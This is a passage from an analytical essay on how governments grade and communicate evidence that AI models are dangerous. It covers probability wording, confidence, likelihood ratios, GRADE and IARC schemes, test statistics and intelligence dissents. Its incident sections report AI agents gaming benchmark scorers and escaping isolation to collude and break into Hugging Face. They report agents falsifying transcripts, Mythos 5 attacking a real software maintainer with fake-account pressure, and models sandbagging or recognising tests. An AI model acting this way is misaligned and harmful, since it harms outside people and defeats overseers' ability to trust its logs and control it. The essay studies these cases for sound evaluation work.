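| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
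| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

In 2019 Wintle and colleagues ran an online test in which 924 people read statements containing the table's probability words and gave the range of numbers they thought each word meant. Without the table, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. Letting people click to open the table, or hover over a word to see its range, made little difference. When the range appeared in brackets right after the word, the overlap rose to 66%.

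The measure of overlap was too strict. Somebody who read "likely" as 60 to 70% lost marks because that range was narrower than 55 to 80%, even though it was entirely inside it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data without this penalty. Agreement was higher in every group, but bracketed numbers still worked best. Mandel and Irwin also accepted the original conclusion that intelligence agencies' current methods fail to give writers and readers a shared meaning.

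Readers of climate reports have the same difficulty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested sentences from its reports on people in 24 countries and 17 languages, who generally read the words as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the range beside the word helped there too. If readers treat findings about AI models the same way, they will underestimate a danger that officials call "very likely" and overestimate one called "very unlikely".

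Official lists also define the same terms differently. "Likely" means 55 to 80% in an American intelligence report, 55 to 75% in a British one and at least 66% in an IPCC report. A committee of scientists and intelligence analysts could easily agree that serious misuse of a model is "likely" but mean different probabilities.

Researchers have tried to make probability words clearer by building lists from the numbers that people naturally attach to each word. In tests on climate science and intelligence, readers understood these lists better than the official ones. But printing the number is simpler and works for readers who have never seen any list. Some analysts worry that a number sounds more precise than their knowledge. They can give a range, which is still clearer than a word that readers may take to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

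### Confidence is a separate judgment

Two estimates can give the same probability and still deserve different levels of confidence. Suppose two testers each report that a jailbreak works 10% of the time. One succeeded in 100 of 1,000 attempts, so the true rate is probably between about 8% and 12%. The other succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%. Officials should have much more confidence in the first estimate, even though it doesn't imply that the jailbreak is more likely to work.

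An agency can have high confidence in a low probability. After long and varied testing, for example, it might be highly confident that a model is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. An agency could also have low confidence in a 50% estimate because nobody has investigated the risk.

Probability and confidence are not fully independent, though. A 99% probability can be only slightly too low, and it would be hard to justify with poor evidence. Writing "almost certain" and then "low confidence" would be close to a contradiction, even in separate sentences.

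Readers often confuse probability and confidence. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that analysts and members of the public both treated the two as related. Words such as "low confidence" shifted people's best estimate more than they widened the range around it. A minister who reads that an attack is "likely", with low confidence, may think it less likely than the analyst meant, when the right response is to find out more. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, also warns that decision-makers can misread how the two are related and misjudge how uncertain the analysts are. Duke ran two experiments comparing four ways of conveying confidence.

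A finding may be clearer if it states what could change the estimate. It could say, "We put the chance that this jailbreak gives attackers new abilities at 30%. Running the same requests on other models would take a day and could move that to 5% or 80%." The minister then knows how likely the danger is and how much the estimate could change by tomorrow, whereas "low confidence" would convey only that the evidence is weak.

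### How much another report adds

Officials can use the same odds calculation for warnings about a model as for reports of a secret factory. They need a starting probability, called the prior, and a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a company would report a dangerous jailbreak in 80% of cases where one existed and in 20% of cases where none did. A report from that company would have a likelihood ratio of 80 divided by 20, or four.

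If the prior is 10%, the odds that the danger is real are 1 to 9. The report multiplies them by four, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. Reports from other companies multiply the odds by four again, as long as they are equally strong and independent:

| Number of reports | If all are independent | If all repeat the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
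| 3 | 88% | 31% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 31% |

Six warnings could therefore justify near certainty or leave the danger less likely than not, depending on whether they are independent, and they might look the same in both cases. The calls from at least five other companies after Amazon's warning about Fable 5 could have been independent warnings or repeats of Amazon's. The Admiralty code does not prevent a grader from mistaking five repeated warnings for independent ones and changing the credibility rating to 1, which means "confirmed".

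Many real cases are in between. The companies might have heard about Amazon's jailbreak and briefly tried it themselves. If each of the five later reports were only 1.2 times as likely when the danger was real as when it wasn't, together they would raise the probability of real danger from 31% to about 53%. Choosing 1.2 requires judgment, but officials who choose a number at least have to ask what the other companies did.

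The prior can matter more than the report. An official who starts at 1% would reach about 4% after one report, while another who starts at 50% would reach 80%. They could argue about Amazon's evidence when their real disagreement is about how likely the model was to be dangerous before the report. The likelihood ratio also isn't fixed for a given company. If every model has narrow jailbreaks, a report of a narrow jailbreak has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that a model is unusually dangerous, however honest and skilled the testers are.

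### Grading the Amazon report

The letter for Amazon's report depends partly on whom the grader treats as the source. Amazon's researchers ran the experiment, but Scott Bessent heard about it from Andy Jassy, who was describing other people's work. The number depends on the claim. These are grades that two fair-minded people might have given on the morning of 12 June, using what has since become public about the report:

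| Claim | One fair grader | Another fair grader |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a request made Fable 5 do security work it had refused | B2: skilled researchers with direct access, and a familiar kind of weakness | C3: a competitor whose record on such reports is unknown, and nobody has repeated the test |
| This gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere | C4: officials infer it from the report, but other models could already find many flaws | F6: no identified source has tested it |

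Both graders could defend all of their choices. The choice between B and C depends on whether Amazon's rival models matter more than the money it stood to lose from a shutdown. The choice between 4 and 6 depends on whether general knowledge about other models is enough to cast doubt on this claim, or only a test of the same requests would count.

By the end of June, the first claim deserved a 1 from both. Anthropic had a strong reason to deny that the technique worked, but it built a filter to stop it. Katie Moussouris had read the same report, so her account did not count as a second source. She also denied that the result was a bypass, so a grader should attach the 1 to what the model did and not to the word "jailbreak". Anthropic had reported tests in which other models found the same flaws, which weakened the second claim. Those tests needed a grade too, and a grader who gave Amazon a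 C for having competing products could hardly give Anthropic an A.

A single B2 grade at the top of the report would have been reasonable for the first claim but badly misleading for the second. The police scheme makes this mistake easier to notice because an officer has to write down how the source knew each claim. Amazon's researchers knew directly what Fable 5 had done in their own tests, but an officer grading the claim about new abilities would find that none of the public accounts describes a source who knew it to be true.

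### Grading a whole body of evidence

The Admiralty code grades single reports. Officials who have a laboratory trial, some benchmark scores and several incident reports need to judge them together, and medical researchers widely use a method called GRADE to do this. For each outcome, such as deaths from a disease, they rate their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low.

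Raters lower the grade if the studies were badly run, had inconsistent or imprecise results, or tested something different from the question at hand, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise the grade for observational studies, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

The trial of AI help for laboratory novices shows how this could work for uplift. Hong and colleagues assigned people at random, so the evidence starts with a grade of high. Their estimate ranged from AI help reducing the success rate to more than doubling it, which is imprecise enough to lower the grade to moderate. The tasks only modelled the work of building a virus, so a cautious rater might lower it again, to low. Officials would have to lower it further for a claim about a model released in 2026, because the trial tested models from mid-2025. Another rater might deduct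 less, but both would have to give their reasons, and a developer could answer each one.

GRADE is less suitable for showing that a model has a capability. Doctors distrust a single patient's recovery as evidence for a treatment because the patient might have recovered without it. But if a model writes a working attack on a program whose flaw nobody has published, and another team gets the same result, there is little doubt that the model can do so. A rater who treated this evidence as a case report would still give it very low certainty.

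The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has a scheme closer to that question. Its experts review studies of people, animals and biological mechanisms, then put each substance or activity into one of four groups: carcinogenic, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic, or not classifiable. They classify hazard (whether something can cause cancer), not risk (how much cancer it causes at the levels people encounter).

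In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) put processed meat in its top group, alongside tobacco, because there was strong evidence that it causes cancer, not because eating it is as dangerous as smoking. The agency cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million from tobacco. In July 2023, it classified the sweetener aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. On the same day, a separate expert committee on food additives left the acceptable daily intake unchanged. The two conclusions were compatible, but a reader who saw only the first could easily have thought that diet drinks were unsafe.

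A hazard label for AI models would cause the same confusion. "Can help with cyberattacks" is true of nearly every capable model, so a top hazard group based on that ability would include both Fable 5 and the free models that attackers already use. Even if the label were accurate, readers couldn't tell from it whether withdrawing one of these models would prevent any harm.

IARC's approach therefore suits the claim that a model has a dangerous capability, as long as officials specify the task and the version they tested. GRADE suits claims about uplift and likely harm, which depend on comparisons and on the size of an effect. For an outside report that nobody has replicated yet, asking how the source knows, as police do, is more useful than assigning the Admiralty code's letter and number. The code is most defensible for secret reports about people's intentions, which officials often cannot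 test. Officials should print a probability beside the grade in those cases.

Under GRADE, medical panels also rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of their advice. They may strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if patients are likely to die without it, but they must publish both ratings. On 12 June, officials could likewise have rated the evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers new abilities "very low certainty" and still argued for taking the model offline while somebody ran the comparison.

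## What tests and incidents can show about a model

Anyone comparing Fable 5 with other models in June would have had to choose the tasks, settings and number of attempts. These choices can change a capability test's result by more than the real difference between two models.

### Choices that change the result

To test whether a model can break into business software, a government laboratory needs a set of tasks, such as 40 programs with a flaw in each. If the tasks are too easy, every good model solves them and the test cannot distinguish between the models. If the flaws are public, the model may have memorised the published attacks during training. Testers can guard against this by keeping tasks private. Two of the nine benchmarks CAISI used to evaluate DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, were private, including a software engineering test that CAISI had built.

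Some benchmark tasks are impossible. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, a model has to attack each program through one particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked that way, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model that solved every possible task would therefore score only 60 to 70%, and officials might wrongly conclude that it had room to improve.

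Testers also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that must answer immediately may fail a task that it would complete if it had a hundred steps, a way to run its own code and a second attempt. Attackers can keep adjusting their methods for weeks, so a quick test tends to understate what they could get the model to do.

A finding of danger usually needs results from tests with safeguards off, which measure the model's capability, and from tests with safeguards on, which measure what customers can reach. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that some developers have reported only tests with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a jailbreak.

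A score of 30% also means little until testers run the same tasks on other models, or on people. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes about half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, with more allowance for uncertainty about the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A law that restricted models with a horizon above 24 hours could therefore depend on who the human testers were, since a model measured at 24 hours might have a horizon of 10 hours or 55. The rate of growth was much more stable, changing by less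 than 10% in every variation.

Scoring can also go wrong. During OpenAI's ExploitGym runs in July 2026, AI agents worked out how to produce the proof of success without doing the task. METR's understanding is that OpenAI's automatic scorer did not check how an agent had succeeded, so it would have accepted the proof and given high scores for cheating.

### What a few dozen trials can show

Suppose testers try a jailbreak 50 times and it never works. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^50. At a rate of 6% that chance is about 4.5%, so the result is hard to reconcile with a rate above 6%, but it doesn't rule out lower rates. A jailbreak that worked 1% of the time would still fail all 50 attempts in about 60% of such tests, and an attacker who automated 10,000 attempts with it would get around 100 successes.

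If no attack succeeds during testing, the upper limit on the attack success rate at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Testers who want to bring that limit down to 0.1% therefore need about 3,000 trials without a success. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what attackers would do. Repeating one prompt fifty times gives good evidence about that prompt but poor evidence about others that attackers might try.

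Comparing two models takes even more trials. Say a new model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks (30%) and an older one completes 10 (25%), a difference of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40), or about 10 points. The 95% interval extends about twice that on either side, from roughly minus 15 to plus 25 points, so the new model may be much better at hacking or somewhat worse. Yet a press officer could accurately write that it "solved 20% more tasks", because 12 is 20% more than 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points at these rates, testers would need about 1,250 trials of each model. They would need somewhat fewer if they gave both models the same tasks and compared the results task by task.

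One success shows that a model can do something at least once. It does not show uplift, even if an older model fails its only trial. If both models succeed half the time, a single trial of each will produce this result one time in four.

### Failures with other explanations

A model may fail a test because the testers did not elicit its abilities well or because it refused to try. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no sabotage in tests of four models but recorded frequent refusals. A model that refuses a task cannot sabotage it, so these refusals are not evidence that it would have done the work honestly. A report should list them as a separate result.

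In principle, a model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so if its training or instructions gave it a reason to look weak. A model that sandbags well would give the same wrong answers as a weak one, but testers can look for sandbagging by briefly training the model on correct answers. If its score then rises more than such brief training would explain, it probably had the ability already. A low score is therefore better evidence of inability when testers have tried several ways of raising it.

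Tests that use only old attacks can also give false reassurance, since a developer that has trained its filter on those attacks should pass. In experiments on agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent is working on, CAISI concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive because new systems can resist known attacks and still have other weaknesses.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model solved most of METR's tasks, leaving too few hard ones to find its limit. METR then added longer tasks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons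 of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months.

The update also covered work that needs judgment, where models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR employees found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. A serious attack may require both verifiable work, such as writing code that runs correctly, and judgment, such as deciding whom to attack and when to stop. Officials who extrapolate from results on verifiable work could overestimate the danger. They could also miss a sudden improvement in judgment, because testers have fewer good ways to score it.

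A finding of uplift compares a deployed model with other available tools. The deployed model may stay the same for six months while the best available model becomes able to complete tasks three times as long. The test of the deployed model is still accurate, but the comparison is out of date, so a finding of uplift needs a date and a plan for repeating the comparison.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

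In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Unlike the June 2026 order, it came with figures. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose official summary is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. Its main results on capability and security were these:

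- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. On software engineering and hacking it solved "over 20% more tasks".
- With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models with 8%.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

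Chance is very unlikely to explain the jailbreak result. Even if CAISI had used only 50 requests on each side, the confidence interval around the 86-point gap would run from about 76 to 96 points. The other two figures are harder to interpret. If DeepSeek solved 40 tasks out of 100, "20% more" could mean 48 tasks or 60. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 6% against 0.5% or 96% against 8%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company choosing a model.

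The comparison also mixed two kinds of product. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their downloaded weights, the files of numbers that make up a model. That was a fair test of a model that anyone can download. But DeepSeek's own online service might have had additional filters, and customers normally reach closed American models only through such a service. In its later assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI cautioned that users can circumvent the safeguards of such models. If so, their refusal rate shows how careful the developer was, but not much about what a determined attacker could get from them.

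The evaluation is good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak and its capabilities lagged. A weaker model that complies may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. But the evaluation does not establish that the models gave attackers uplift, because the summary reports no test of what attackers could have obtained elsewhere. The hijacking result supports the separate finding that the models were risky for people who built products on them.

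Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further in the same announcement, saying the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had described its results as preliminary, according to MeriTalk. In a blog post, Hartford called the evaluation a "political hit piece" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware. The summary reports neither, so the objection answers Lutnick's word "dangerous" better than it answers the measurements. There was still reason for caution, because the administration had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement combined security results with the models' prices, their popularity and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Anyone who wanted a neutral estimate of danger would have had to separate these.

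CAISI's later evaluations are easier to use. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 lagged leading American models by about eight months. If that gap persists, keeping a dangerous capability out of a closed model delays attackers' access to it by months, unless someone also restricts open models. When CAISI (2025) tested other models in December 2025, it warned that it had expanded one set of questions and that the scores were not directly comparable with September's. For GLM-5.2, CAISI published a chart of hacking ability with 95% intervals, on a scale where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solved a task 10% of the time would solve it about 53% of the time after gaining 400 points. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and below public models such as GPT-5.5. This comparison is close to what an official assessing uplift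 needs, although it describes general ability and not the particular misuse in question.

### Replaying an incident in Britain

Incidents can expose behaviour that no test was designed to look for. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had given several models the same challenge of breaking into a simulated network, with live internet access and some safety filters turned off. By the institute's count, reported in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

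In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The danger came from the model's own conduct, whereas the dispute over Fable 5 was about what users might do with it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 35%. But all the runs were on one challenge, with internet access on and the filters off, and the rate might be very different on another challenge.

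The logs recorded what Mythos 5 had done but did not establish why. It had referred to the people it attacked as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would be harmful and outside its task.

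After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even after sixteen it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. The ban therefore usually worked, though with so few samples the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31%. Investigators can change a single fact in a model's situation and watch what it does, which they can't do with an informant's past. Here the result counts strongly against an honest mistake as the whole explanation.

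Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 suspected the replay was itself a simulation, where attacking would harm nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues think this did not much affect their main findings on Mythos 5, but they left out GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, because it recognised the simulation too often. Six of the seven models they kept frequently attacked in situations that the models themselves described as harmful when asked. That result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

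To find out whether the behaviour was specific to one incident, they wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task, and they classified the reasons that models gave in their written reasoning when they stopped short:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
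|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 got the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties, so it might attack if the job were easier, and it did continue the attack in the replay, where Mythos 5 had already done the preparation. An official who saw only the scores would reasonably treat the two models as equally safe.

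Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also more often recognised that the challenge was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may instead overstate how often it would attack real people.

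Anthropic also concluded from its own analysis that the model's reasoning leaned towards treating its targets as simulated. Anthropic and AISI had worked closely and shared transcripts and findings, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be. AISI was also examining a failure of its own test. It has passed the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

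### What logs showed about the Hugging Face intrusion

Two weeks before AISI noticed its incident, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 joined the attack. They were mainly looking for information about how the benchmark's scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and were trying to cheat.

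METR sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days in July and August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. Investigators can use records like these to establish things that a simulated test leaves in doubt. The agents got past a real company's defences and into its systems. They also cooperated on a large scale, which a benchmark for isolated agents could not have measured even if it had worked perfectly. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts and gives outside support for one part of the chronology.

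It is much harder to say how likely the models were to attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the shared channel for at least four hours when the attack began quickly took part, but fewer than 4% of all the agents OpenAI launched did. Both figures are correct, but the first covers only agents that had already found the others and started cheating, while the second includes agents that may never have had the opportunity. A ministry could make the same models look almost harmless or almost certain to attack by choosing which figure to publish.

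The logs were incomplete and partly unreliable. METR estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel. Some agents learned to make a transcript show one action while they carried out another, and METR found this kind of falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small and obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. METR says the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the three reviewers.

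OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR agreed to leave out the effectiveness of safeguards and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and it acknowledged weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators. METR still improved the evidence. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample would make attacks look common. After METR pointed out what was missing, OpenAI provided another 1,196, selected more broadly, and METR substantially revised its report.

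The intrusion provides limited evidence for restricting a public model. About 95% of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI has since restricted access to that model, so METR could not replay the incident as AISI had done. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public, but they ran with its hacking filters off. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not test this. To find that GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous to its customers or their targets, a government would need evidence from runs with the filters on.

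A log search that finds no incidents may have missed some. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which staff found while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automatic scan flagged, and found no others as serious. The second search is much stronger evidence that no other cases that serious occurred, but Anthropic might have kept relying on the first if METR had not requested material.

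### What a test report has to contain

Many of these problems are visible only to readers who know how a test was run. *STREAM* is a reporting standard for AI tests that McCaslin and colleagues developed with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and other organisations. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and so far covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, but they say that extending it to hacking would be fairly simple. For a government finding, the most useful criteria come down to this:

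- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how the testers elicited its abilities
- the threat that the test is meant to measure, and what result would show the capability to be present or absent
- the number and type of tasks, with an example and the model's answer
- who or what scored the answers, and how well the scorers agreed
- the number of runs, the average result and its uncertainty, and results under other conditions
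- how people performed on the same tasks, or some other comparison
- what evidence would show the conclusion to be wrong, and whether the testers wrote this down beforehand

Meeting the first item would have answered several questions about the evidence against Fable 5. The second is especially useful when officials are under pressure, because it stops them from deciding what counts as dangerous after seeing the score. Outsiders can apply the checklist to reports that were not written to follow it, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three developers' reports from the previous spring. But *STREAM* covers only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test could meet every criterion.

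Officials will sometimes have good reason to withhold part of a report, because publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive details to an independent body and publishing its statement about them. METR took a similar approach in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and included a table of what METR could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take the conclusion largely on trust, but they know how much they are taking on trust. A government could do the same with a jailbreak by letting an outside laboratory repeat it and report how often it worked, on which version and on which other models.

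Uplift is the most disputed part of a finding that a model is dangerous, and official guidance on evaluating it is still a draft. NIST is taking comments on its guide until 22 February 2027.

### Scoring a jailbreak

A severity score would let officials compare a new jailbreak with earlier ones. Software security has had such a scale for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. For jailbreaks, the obvious ingredients are breadth, uplift and ease. An invented scale might look like this:

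| Score | Breadth | Uplift | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works for one request | Free tools give the same help | Takes experts weeks |
| 1 | One kind of task | Saves attackers some time | Takes an expert a day |
| 2 | Several kinds of task | Lets less skilled people succeed | Takes a skilled user an hour |
| 3 | Most forbidden requests | Gives abilities no other tool gives | Anyone can copy and paste it |

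Testers could measure a jailbreak's breadth by trying it on a fixed list of forbidden requests, its ease by giving people of different skill levels a time limit to carry it out, and its uplift by running the same tasks on other tools. CAISI's jailbreak test of DeepSeek would have supported high scores for breadth and ease but no score for uplift.

The three scores are harder to combine into one. Suppose one jailbreak makes a weak model answer anything and anybody can copy it, so it scores 3 for breadth, 0 for uplift and 3 for ease. Another takes a skilled user an hour and works for only one kind of task, but gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, so it scores 1, 3 and 2. Both add up to 6, which hides the difference in uplift. Multiplying the scores fixes this example, giving 0 and 6, but it would also give 0 to a jailbreak that worked for a single request, because its breadth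 score would be 0 however harmful the answer. It is safer to publish all three scores and treat uplift as the one that can justify a restriction. Breadth and ease then show how many people could exploit the jailbreak and how soon.

The draft scale from Anthropic and its partners rates how easy a jailbreak is to find separately from how easy it is to turn into an attack. This distinction is useful because press coverage can make a jailbreak easy to find overnight without making its output easier to use. Scores also need dates and versions, since a filter can reduce a jailbreak's breadth within a week and a new free model can eliminate its uplift.

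Even a well-measured score would describe severity, not the likelihood of harm, and users of the software scale have often confused the two. A jailbreak should have no uplift score if nobody has measured its uplift. If officials entered a 3 to be cautious, or a developer entered a 0 because its own tests had found nothing, the number would look like a result despite the gap in the evidence.

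## How dissent is recorded and whether it changes findings

Officials can agree on a model's test results and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. They may record the disagreement in the finding, reduce it to a phrase such as "most experts believe", or leave it out. In October 2002, the US intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons included a detailed dissent about whether Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme. The dissenters turned out to be right, but they did not change the finding. Anyone cleared to read the estimate could read their objections, but the public learned very little about them. Doubts about the Iraqi informant known as Curveball, by contrast, never reached Colin Powell.

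### The aluminium tubes

In 2001, US agencies discovered that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. UN resolutions banned the purchase whatever its purpose. The dispute was over whether Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it, or for ordinary artillery rockets.

The CIA wrote on 10 April 2001 that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". A day later the Energy Department replied that they were more likely to be for something else. It reported in May that Iraq had bought similar tubes for rockets, and in August that the earlier tubes had the same alloy, diameter and length. The walls were also more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium centrifuge rotors. By the autumn of 2002, the agencies had taken these positions:

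| Body | Relevant expertise | Purpose of the tubes | Had Iraq restarted its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | A few centrifuge analysts | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Foreign armed forces | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Energy Department | The government's main nuclear experts | Probably rockets | Yes, on other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | General analysis | Probably rockets | No compelling case |
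| Army's National Ground Intelligence Center | Conventional weapons, including rockets | Very unlikely to be rockets | Outside its field |
| National Security Agency and the satellite imagery agency | Collecting intelligence | Centrifuges | Yes |

The estimate stated that "most agencies" thought the tubes were compelling evidence of a nuclear programme. That was true only because the count included the two agencies in the last row, which collect intelligence but do not weigh all the evidence on a question. The four agencies that do weigh all the evidence were evenly split.

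The Army centre's analysts were the government's rocket specialists, but they still got the answer wrong. They did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own 81-millimetre rocket, whose tubes had exactly the same wall thickness as the tubes in dispute. The Energy Department had published those dimensions a year earlier, but the Army analysts said they had never received them. Their mistake made the CIA more confident.

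The CIA could have checked whether the tubes were for centrifuges by getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. One of its officers suggested this in early September 2002, but the agency refused because it had already concluded that they were. It had also sent most of its papers on the subject only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not respond to the papers. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later testified that he had not known about the dispute until September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

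### Who read the dissents

The estimate's opening summary mentioned the Energy Department's view in brackets and gave the State Department's wider dissent in a box. An annex set out both agencies' arguments about the tubes at length. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that a one-page summary for President Bush also described their view of the tubes. Members of Congress could read the full estimate in a secure room, but *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past its five-page summary.

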